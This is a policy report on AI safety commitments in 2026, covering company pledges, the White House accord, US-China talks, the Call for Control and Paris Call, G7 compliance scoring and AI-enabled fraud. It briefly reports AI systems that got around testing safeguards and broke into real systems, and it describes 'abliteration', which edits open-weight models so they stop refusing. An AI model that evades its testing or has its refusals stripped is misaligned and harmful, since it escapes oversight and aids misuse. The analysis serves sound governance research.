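Revisions can improve a policy and keep it up to date, but outsiders may find frequent ones hard to follow. Anthropic lists four versions after 3.0, the last of which took effect on 8 July 2026, less than five months after 3.0 did. It publishes a marked-up copy with each one so readers can see what changed. California now requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but the developer can still weaken the framework.

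Anthropic still held models back after dropping the pledge. Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, reports that in October 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company by saying it had delayed Mythos for four months. On 30 November the company postponed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei was prepared to wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He was also urging the federal government to adopt pauses in training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

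A delayed release is narrower than the original promise, which also covered training. Anthropic also decided on the delay only at the time, so neither the public nor a rival considering its own pause could have counted on it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic showed in November that it was willing, but nothing in its policy since February has required it to pause on its own.

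### The White House agreement of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published a two-page agreement with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It has two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed commitments in 2023, are not among the six.

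*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four points. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' abilities and alignment, meaning how far a model does what its developer intends. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work, an independent outsider should also assess them, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

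The agreement originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies, which by then included SpaceX in place of xAI, met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Point | Date agreed in December | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Whether the roadmap appeared; the standards only if the company publishes them |
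| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether the company says it has one, but not how well it works |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, if disclosed; the findings only if someone publishes them |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Often its members; whether it met only if the company says so |

The roadmap is the easiest item to check, because the companies promised to announce it. Checking the others depends on what each company chooses to reveal. The audit could be the most informative, but the companies have no deadline for finishing one. They will also choose their own auditors, which gives them an incentive to avoid strict ones. The same incentive weakened the audit that California dropped from its law. Desai (2026), the CEO of Schellman, asks in *Fortune* who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though Schellman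 sells such assessments and so has an interest in the answer.

Even the auditor's job is unclear. Under the September text, the auditor is to assess whether a company's controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the internal team and the auditor will "monitor model safety". Checking a company's controls might take an auditor a few weeks a year, while monitoring its models could require constant access. The December statement also emphasises models that access computer systems unexpectedly, which is a failure of control, more than customers who deliberately misuse a model. The original agreement does cover the abilities those customers would want.

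The agreement carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable. It called the framework in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the agreement as a start. Its text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

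The dates improve on the White House pledges of 2023, which had no schedule for reporting progress. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, showing what they had done about each one. For the September agreement, that report would be due at the end of March 2027. A short public report from each company by then, giving the auditor's name and the audit's scope and main findings, would let outsiders check three of the four points much better without exposing security details.

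### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest promises are the least specific. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, and on 4 December the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced the resulting principles, which call for AI that serves people and the environment, prudence with frontier AI, and human accountability. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

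The Ditchley Foundation presents the principles as values against which people might judge their choices, not as a system of regulation, so they set no deadlines and don't require anyone to publish a document. It is also unclear who has promised to follow them. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories of ten principles, but the foundation describes people from those companies as participants who contributed to the text.

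## What governments have agreed with one another

All the companies in September's White House agreement are American, so it does not cover Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. China's government has the most direct power over Moonshot, as the US government does over OpenAI and Anthropic. Both governments therefore need to act if a limit on misuse is to cover both countries' models.

### The American and Chinese accounts

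American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in May 2024, then held no further round for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the 2024 talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the American side treated them as a matter of national security and technology governance.

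President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the dialogue on 19 May but described its purpose only in general terms, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, Quartz (2026) reports. China wanted technical talks rather than political ones. The start slipped to September, when officials preparing for Xi's visit to Washington discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

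September's agreement is the best documented because both governments published a text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which are nearly identical. Each sets up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and records an agreement to establish a channel for incidents. The American version schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026". Berkowitz reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI. Because the governments' accounts differ even over the technology's name, their accounts of unwritten understandings deserve some caution.

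The one-page Chinese statement also included a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government accepted a limit on any model. Trump had ruled that out on the eve of the summit, when he said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

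The evidence for November's understandings on "minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions is what Trump and Bessent told television interviewers about a meeting in Shenzhen. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention minimum guardrails or military decisions. Trump and Bessent may have reported the meeting accurately, but China has not publicly committed itself to the understandings they described.

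Bessent described the military understanding in two ways in the interview that AsiaOne reports. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second description covers less, because an AI system that picks a target for one drone is making a military decision but probably not launching a major operation. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that someone switched the system on. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

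### What has started, and whether it covers malicious use

The United States and China have started talks on AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms that they discussed it during economic consultations in September. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents.

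There is much less evidence that the channel works. A week after Bessent spoke, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting reports neither a new round of the dialogue nor a working channel.

Neither government has published an undertaking to curb malicious use by non-state groups. The aim Bessent described for the talks in May does not appear in September's texts. Xi came closest during that visit, when he said the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". He was offering to cooperate, but he named no action. At Shenzhen he also praised joint work against telecommunications and online fraud, but did not connect it to AI.

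The channel could still reduce the risk that the United States blames China for an attack by criminals. Suppose a gang in a third country uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, and investigators trace the model to China. A quick exchange with Beijing could help officials in Washington judge whether the Chinese state was behind the attack. Bessent described a similar purpose for the dialogue when he spoke of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". But the published texts would not require China to pursue the gang, restrain the developer, or even answer.

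Analysts disagree about whether the talks should be more ambitious. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Brookings describes two proposals it considers too ambitious for the next phase. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested that the governments define red lines in areas including cyber operations, biosecurity and use by non-state actors. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework unrealistic, although she considers the spread of cyber and biological attack abilities to non-state actors a pressing shared risk. She favours narrower work, such as technical exchanges on evaluation and joint exercises.

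Agreeing on what counts as an incident seems the better starting point for the two governments, because a red line on use by non-state actors would mean little without that agreement.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Other governments have been more willing to put their names to a text. On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared with 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. It makes three requests:

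- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

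The signatories call for these measures but do not commit to carrying them out. They address the first request to companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory for all developers, and the leaders who signed did not promise to do so. They ask UN members only to "explore" the proposed institution, so a single meeting could satisfy that request.

The Call focuses on failures of control, in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems. It gives less attention to malicious use and names no crime or weapon, though independent testing would help with both problems.

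### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting on 9 November that produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which is separate from the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. Both governments and companies signed the 2026 call, and it deals with malicious use more directly than the Call for Control does. The full text, in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), has three parts.

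The first commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It emphasizes dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but does not mention fraud or disinformation. The participants also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results.

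In the second part, on responsibility, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. They also promise mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is an advance on pledges that begin at release. The phrase "within their control" excludes open-weight models that users have downloaded. For these, developers only acknowledge the danger of users removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", which edits a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests.

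The last part deals with warnings. The signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones, but they agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Policymakers make a firmer promise to provide secure, confidential channels that whistleblowers can use without retaliation. The United Kingdom, which signed, could start by closing the gap in whistleblower protection that the Commons committee identified.

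| Signed | Governments and institutions |
|---|---|
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Call for Control only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, European Commission |
| Paris Call only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Neither | United States, China and many others |

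The table uses the Call for Control's list of 21 September, which remained open to other leaders, and the Dutch government's list for the Paris Call. The Dutch list also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six countries, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably the better guide because a signatory government published it.

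Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent took part in the discussions. No Chinese developer is on either list. The call's provisions on open-weight models therefore do not cover the developers of some of the most capable ones.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair, because the text has no deadlines or penalties and creates no body to check what signatories do. Its demand for "strict compliance" applies to standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so a developer in a country without such standards has little to comply with. The lack of limits is especially disappointing because ministers at Seoul promised in May 2024 to develop shared thresholds, and two and a half years later the signatories in Paris were still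 promising a framework.

Weak promises can still lead to stronger ones, and legislators have already turned some company pledges into law. The quickest improvement would be to set a date for the first standardised evaluation results, so that outsiders could check whether each signatory had published any.

### The United Nations and Bridgetown

The UN includes more countries but moves slowly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, and its remit excludes military uses. It can give governments a common set of facts, as the UN's climate panel does, but it cannot inspect companies.

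At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

The summit's Call to Action mostly concerned investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed that countries share regional pools of the processors that run AI. This has some bearing on safety, because a country without computers or trained staff cannot test a model and has to trust someone else's results. But the summit produced no rule against malicious use, and Guterres's deadline is not binding.

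### How one state could check another's promise

The Call for Control and the Paris Call both mention verification, but neither gives one state the right to check on another. Suppose the United States and China turned "minimum guardrails" into a rule that no developer may publish the weights of a model that scores above 70% on an agreed set of hacking tests, or offer such a model without verifying its users' identities. Each government would then want evidence that did not depend on the other's word.

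| Method | What it could detect | What it would probably miss | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | A model on offer that scores above the limit | A stronger model that nobody submits | Unrepaired software flaws used in the tests |
| Inspection of developers | Missing identity checks; ignored test results | Undeclared sites and models | Weights, training methods, customers' names |
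| Tracking of computing power | Large training runs | Later retraining, and use of a finished model | Size and location of data centres, including military ones |
| Incident exchange | Attacks that the other side concealed | Attacks that neither side noticed | Victims' weaknesses; how a state traced an attack |

Shared tests would start on uneven terms because CAISI can already test Chinese open-weight models, but Chinese officials cannot download closed American ones. Sharing the tests is also risky, since the most realistic hacking tasks use flaws that nobody has repaired, which a rival could use in attacks. The two sides could use repaired flaws instead, though this would make the tests easier, or ask a third country to run the tests.

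Testers also need to know that the model they are testing is the one on sale. The developer could supply a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the model's parameters. Changing even one parameter changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the parameters from it. Inspectors would still need to recompute the code on the machines that serve customers.

Inspectors can test compliance without seeing everything. If 5% of a company's accounts lacked an identity check, inspectors who examined 100 accounts at random would find at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If only 1% lacked a check, the probability would be 63%. The company would reveal 100 records rather than its whole customer list. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has rules of this kind, known as managed access, which let a state cover sensitive equipment or limit inspectors to a random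 selection of rooms. An AI laboratory is harder to inspect safely, because an inspector with a few minutes at certain terminals might be able to copy something worth billions of dollars.

Computing power is easier to track at the scale of frontier training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, takes about 2.9 million chip-days if each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for a leading chip of 2023. With 30,000 such chips, a developer would finish in a little over three months and draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellite images, electricity records and chip sales could help reveal such a site, although newer chips would make it smaller and a developer could spread the work over several places.

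Retraining the finished model to improve its hacking might take 1% of that computing power. Three hundred chips could do it in the same time, and they would be hard to distinguish from any other tenant's chips in a data centre. A gang that only runs the model needs far fewer. Tracking therefore helps a government learn which states and companies could build a dangerous model, but it provides little information about who is misusing one.

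It would also meet political resistance. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect that an inventory of their chips would help enforce those restrictions.

Exchanging incident reports exposes less, and each side could use the reports to test the other's honesty. For example, China might report 60 serious attacks involving its developers' models, while American investigators have independently found 20, including 15 of those China reported. If those 20 are typical, China is reporting about three-quarters of the attacks, and the true total is near 80. That share would be an overestimate if China mainly reported the attacks it expected the Americans to find. Each side would therefore be tempted to hide how much it could detect.

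None of these methods would establish whether a human approved a military strike, because an outsider can see the strike but not the decision behind it. Logs from the command system might show who approved it, but they would also reveal how the military chooses targets and how fast it can respond, and a state could falsify them. The understanding that Bessent announced may still influence how the two militaries write their own rules, but neither can easily detect whether the other is breaking it.

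### The argument over global rules

Trump objects that global rules would constrain AI. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), and BigGo Finance reports that he would not allow strong rules meant to control or suppress AI. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails partly because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

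This objection has some force because compliance is hard to verify. If two rivals agree to hold back a class of models and only one complies, the other gains an advantage that may be military as well as commercial. Leaders in the United States and China have also suspected that talk of danger is a trick. Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help America.

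The Paris signatories argue that the development, use and effects of frontier models cross borders, and that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Open-weight models are an example, since anyone can download them from abroad. They also support part of Trump's case, because if China did not adopt the same limit, American developers would lose business and criminals could still obtain the restricted ability.

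How much an international rule would constrain AI depends on what it covers. Exchanging incident reports does little to reduce anyone's lead, and Trump has already agreed to a channel for it. Common tests might save developers money if one set of results satisfied several governments. Narrow prohibitions, such as the proposed ban on using AI for biological weapons, would barely affect ordinary products. A shared limit on releasing model weights would constrain the technology, as Trump fears, and would need much better verification than the two countries have now.

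The other signatories cannot build a complete system by themselves either, because the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, signed neither text. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Neither country would lose any technological advantage by publishing a definition of an AI incident and naming the office in its capital that will take calls about one.

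## How compliance by governments is scored

The Call for Control and the Paris Call are less than three months old and set no deadlines, so it is too early to score compliance with them. The G7 has a much longer record. The leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States meet every year with the European Union and publish a long list of promises. Since 1996, the G7 Research Group, a network of students, academics and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has scored compliance with a selection of those promises.

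At the 2015 summit Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, cited the group's compliance scores of about 80% for the G7 and 87% for Germany. John Kirton, who directs the group, put compliance with the previous year's promises on AI, quantum technology and digital policy at 91% in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026). He offered the figure as evidence that the G7 is a "proven performer" in governing AI and quantum technology. None of those promises concerns the malicious use of AI.

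### From communiqué to percentage

Analysts first split the summit documents into separate commitments, following the rules in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A commitment must be a reasonably precise promise about what the members themselves will do. "We will" and "we pledge" usually qualify, but "we welcome" does not. A sentence containing "and" can count as two commitments, so the total depends partly on how the analysts divide the text.

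The group then picks about 20 commitments to assess, mainly for their importance and for a fair spread across subjects and documents. It can also consider whether enough information is available and whether a member could comply within a year.

For each commitment, analysts write scoring criteria and search government websites and the news for what each member did before the next summit. Full or nearly full compliance earns +1, and partial compliance or work still in progress earns 0. A member gets −1 if it does nothing or acts against the commitment. It also gets −1 if the analysts find no evidence, so a low score may reflect poor disclosure, as with the scores for company pledges.

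The analysts average these marks across the eight members, counting the EU as one, and convert the average score *s* to a percentage:

(*s* + 1) ÷ 2 × 100.

An average score of +0.5 becomes 75%. If every member complied only partly with every promise, the G7 would score 50%, so the percentage is not the share of promises kept.

### The results for 2025

van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed 20 of the 148 commitments from the June 2025 summit in Canada. Their average was +0.61, or 80%, for the period up to 1 June 2026. The 2024 summit had scored 92% and the 2023 summit 96%.

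| Member | Average score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | +0.90 | 95% |
| Canada | +0.85 | 93% |
| United Kingdom | +0.80 | 90% |
| Germany | +0.55 | 78% |
| Italy | +0.55 | 78% |
| France | +0.45 | 73% |
| United States | +0.45 | 73% |
| Japan | +0.30 | 65% |

Scoring eight members on 20 promises produced 160 individual scores, of which 106 were +1, 45 were 0 and nine were −1. Members therefore complied fully in about 66% of cases, lower than the 80% figure.

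The ranking also depends on how the scale treats failure. Japan came last, but it failed on only one promise and got partial marks on 12. The United States failed on three and still finished higher because it complied fully with 12. Averages for single promises can hide similar differences. A promise to explore ways of putting more pressure on Russia scored 81%, as did one to support critical-minerals projects. Every member complied at least partly with the minerals promise, but the United States got −1 on the Russia promise.

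### What the 91% covers

Six of the 20 promises come under the heading of the digital economy, and together they reproduce Kirton's figure.

| Promise | Average score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Work with developing countries to close digital divides | +0.875 | 94% |
| Sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | +0.75 | 88% |
| Promote investment in quantum technology | +1.00 | 100% |
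| Promote security measures that can withstand quantum computers | +0.75 | 88% |
| Support training for jobs in the quantum sector | +0.75 | 88% |
| Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | +0.75 | 88% |

The six scores add up to 4.875, which gives an average of 0.8125. The formula turns this into 90.6%, or 91% after rounding. No member got −1 on any of the six.

Only two of these commitments are about AI, and both encourage its use. A government could help meet the one on small firms by paying for a bakery to forecast its sales with a model. That may be good policy, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster from using the same model.

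None of the 20 promises includes action against AI-enabled fraud, disinformation or weapons. The promise on quantum-resistant security protects data from future code-breaking. Another offers support to people whom foreign states try to intimidate abroad, and mentions a British-Canadian cyber fund. These two promises might hinder some hackers who use AI, but neither places requirements on the companies that build the models.

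The 91% is also lower than the scores for the two previous summits. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 Évian summit, gives 97% for the digital promises of 2023 and 94% for those of 2024. It gives 83% for the six made in 2025, as of December that year. Its average for all 22 digital promises the group has assessed since 1975 is 74%, which is doubtful because its lowest score for any year is 72% and several are above 90%.

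### The nearest scored promise

A promise on cyberattacks from the June 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, comes closer to malicious use, although it does not mention AI. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) assessed it along with 19 others from the summit's 469 commitments. The leaders said they were "developing and using tools to deter and respond to" malicious behaviour by states and to cyber criminals. They also promised to disrupt the infrastructure that attackers use and to coordinate better on attribution, which means working out who was behind an attack.

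The analysts drew six criteria from the commitment: developing tools, using them, deterring attacks, responding to attacks, disrupting infrastructure and coordinating on attribution. A member needed strong action on at least four to earn +1. Action on three could earn 0, and action on two or fewer earned −1. Arrests, new laws and funding counted as strong action, while a speech or a statement of intent counted as weak.

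All eight members got full marks, for an average of 100%. Rudolph and MacKellar list dozens of actions, and these are among the more substantial.

| Member | Score | Examples of credited actions |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | A military cyber command; C$10 million for a centre on attributing attacks |
| France | +1 | Dismantling a network of infected computers; closing a criminal messaging service with Dutch police |
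| Germany | +1 | A draft law on companies' cybersecurity duties; a task force on attacks and election interference |
| Italy | +1 | A cybersecurity law; proposed heavier penalties for breaking into critical systems |
| Japan | +1 | Security labels for connected devices; cybersecurity equipment for Cambodia |
| United Kingdom | +1 | Sanctions on 16 members of the Russian gang Evil Corp |
| United States | +1 | Seizing 39 web domains linked to sales of hacking and fraud tools; charging ten Chinese nationals |
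| European Union | +1 | Security requirements for digital products; sanctions on three Russian officers over a 2020 attack on Estonia |

Some of these actions probably hindered criminals. Others have little to do with the promise, such as France's purchase of an undersea cable maker and its appointment of a minister for AI.

Japan's full marks look generous. The analysts credit it with actively disrupting criminals' infrastructure, but the actions they list include no arrest, seizure or takedown. Most are meetings, partnerships and aid to other countries. Japan may still have met four of the other criteria. A score of 0 would have lowered the G7's average for this promise from 100% to 94%.

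The evidence that involves AI is mostly about protecting AI systems or using AI for defence. Britain got credit for a code of practice on securing AI systems. Seven of the members also got credit for attending a December 2024 meeting of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which discussed using AI to improve cybersecurity. According to the Italian news site Decode39, the working group later added protection against malicious generative AI to its agenda. That work is more closely related to misuse, but the Apulia score barely measures its progress.

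### How much the scores can show

The group assessed about 4% of the Apulia commitments and 14% of those from Kananaskis. It did not choose them at random, so readers cannot assume that the rest fared equally well. The Global Governance Program acknowledges this and says the selection is meant to represent the whole summit. A representative selection can still leave out a small subject. The group could correct this by adding a commitment on AI misuse each year. It might start with commitments made by ministers, which its method can also cover. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers made commitments on secure AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted ministerial declaration on digital and technology*.

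Vague promises are easier to keep than specific ones. In 2025 all eight members got full marks for "taking actions that support biological diversity". Almost any environment ministry does that every year. The lowest score, 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. No member fully complied, perhaps because outsiders could check whether an adequate roadmap existed.

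The group has tried to adjust its scores for ambition, but it judges ambition mainly by the verb in a promise. "Taking actions" counts as ambitious and "develop a roadmap" does not, although the roadmap is much easier to check. By December 2025, members had scored 78% on ambitious promises and 70% on the others. The group's manual gives the second figure as 35% and calls the result paradoxical, but most of the gap it reports arises because analysts halved that figure as a penalty for low ambition.

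Governments also get credit for things they were going to do anyway. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, counted towards the EU's Apulia score. The European Commission had proposed it in 2022, and the European Parliament had approved it three months before the summit. Germany's draft law implemented an EU directive that the country already had to adopt by October 2024, and its parliament did not pass the law until November 2025. A few credited events took place before the summit ended, including an American cyber dialogue with Spain on 12 June 2024. Removing them would not change the American score, because the United States took plenty of later actions.

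The manual generally excludes action taken before a promise, with exceptions such as when a member has already done everything required and does not reverse it. Analysts do not have to show that the promise caused the action that followed, so a government that fulfils a promise by chance can still get full marks.

Setbacks are easier to miss. In January 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board, who were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The analysts' account of American compliance does not mention the dismissals. They might not have outweighed the sanctions and seizures, but a fair assessment should at least have included them.

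None of these scores measures the effect of a government's actions. Suppose Canada takes strong action on four of the Apulia criteria and its losses to hackers double, while Italy takes strong action on three and its losses halve. Canada would still get +1 and Italy 0. The manual suggests estimating potential impact by multiplying each member's compliance by the size of its economy. This would at least give more weight to the United States, where most of the G7's frontier developers are based, but a large economy can still spend money on measures that don't work.

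The group's main defence is that it judges members against what they promised, whether or not the promises were enough to solve the problem. It warns readers not to assume that a G7 promise caused an action without first tracing how the government reached its decision. It also argues that leaders would hardly spend so long negotiating promises they meant to ignore. That is a reasonable point about intentions, but a sincere leader can still fail to get a law through parliament.

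A better argument for the method is that others can check the work. The 816-page Apulia report cites a source for nearly every action, and the group invites corrections and can revise its scores. The scores also change with events. Between December 2024 and May 2025, as the Trump administration replaced Biden's, the American average for the Apulia promises fell from 95% to 75%. The method is therefore useful for comparing what members did about the same promise, but much less useful for rating how well the G7 governs AI with a single percentage.

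### When developers report on themselves

The G7 has addressed the misuse of advanced models more directly in a voluntary code of conduct for the companies that develop them. Its members published the code in October 2023 as a result of talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process. In it, they ask developers to look for dangers such as help with weapons or offensive hacking, and to watch for patterns of misuse after release.

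The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Developers answer a questionnaire about how they assess risks, secure their models and label AI-made content, among other things. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD publishes their answers but does not score them or check whether they are true.

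The Toronto analysts are independent of the governments they score, but they can use only public information. Developers know far more about their own safeguards and can choose what to leave out. A company might describe its filters for weapons questions in detail without saying how often testers get past them. Readers can learn a good deal about a company's procedures from such an answer, but not whether the company follows them.

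It would help if the OECD asked each developer more specific questions, such as how many attempts outside testers needed to get past its safeguards on hacking and biology, and whether that number had risen since the previous report. An AI security institute could then repeat a few of the tests. Each developer would have to agree because the framework is voluntary, but readers could learn something from a refusal if the OECD published it.

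## Fraud: commitments, enforcement and losses

Fraud has better official statistics than any other malicious use of AI, because victims report it to banks and the police, and governments publish the totals. These figures don't depend on developers, who can leave awkward numbers out of a questionnaire. Fraud is therefore a good place to look for evidence that a commitment reduced harm.

### How AI changes a fraud

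A fraudster has to find a victim, pose as someone the victim trusts, keep the conversation going until the victim pays, and then move the money out of reach.

Many fraudsters used to send the same crude message to millions of people. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that the crudeness helped them because it put off all but the most credulous, so they spent less time on people who wouldn't pay. AI changes that calculation by making each conversation cheaper. Suppose a conversation costs $20 in labor and a successful fraud brings in $2,000. Only people with more than a 1% chance of paying are worth pursuing. If a chatbot can hold the same conversation for 20 cents, the break-even chance drops to 0.01%, and much warier people become worth pursuing.

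AI is most visible in impersonation. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake social profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and videos of public figures or relatives. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) explains that chatbots can also quickly write an official-sounding email that appears to come from a chief executive and asks for a wire transfer. Some gangs still use physical props. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) describes a gang in Eswatini that posed as Brazilian federal police on video calls. Officers seized its replica of a Brazilian police station, including uniforms.

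Romance and investment frauds can take weeks of conversation. Large scam centres in South-East Asia have used thousands of workers for this, many of them trafficked and held by force. A language model can translate for these workers, keep track of what each victim has said, and let one person handle many more chats. This work depends more on general language ability than voice cloning does, so safeguards on frontier models, including know-your-customer checks, are more likely to hinder it.

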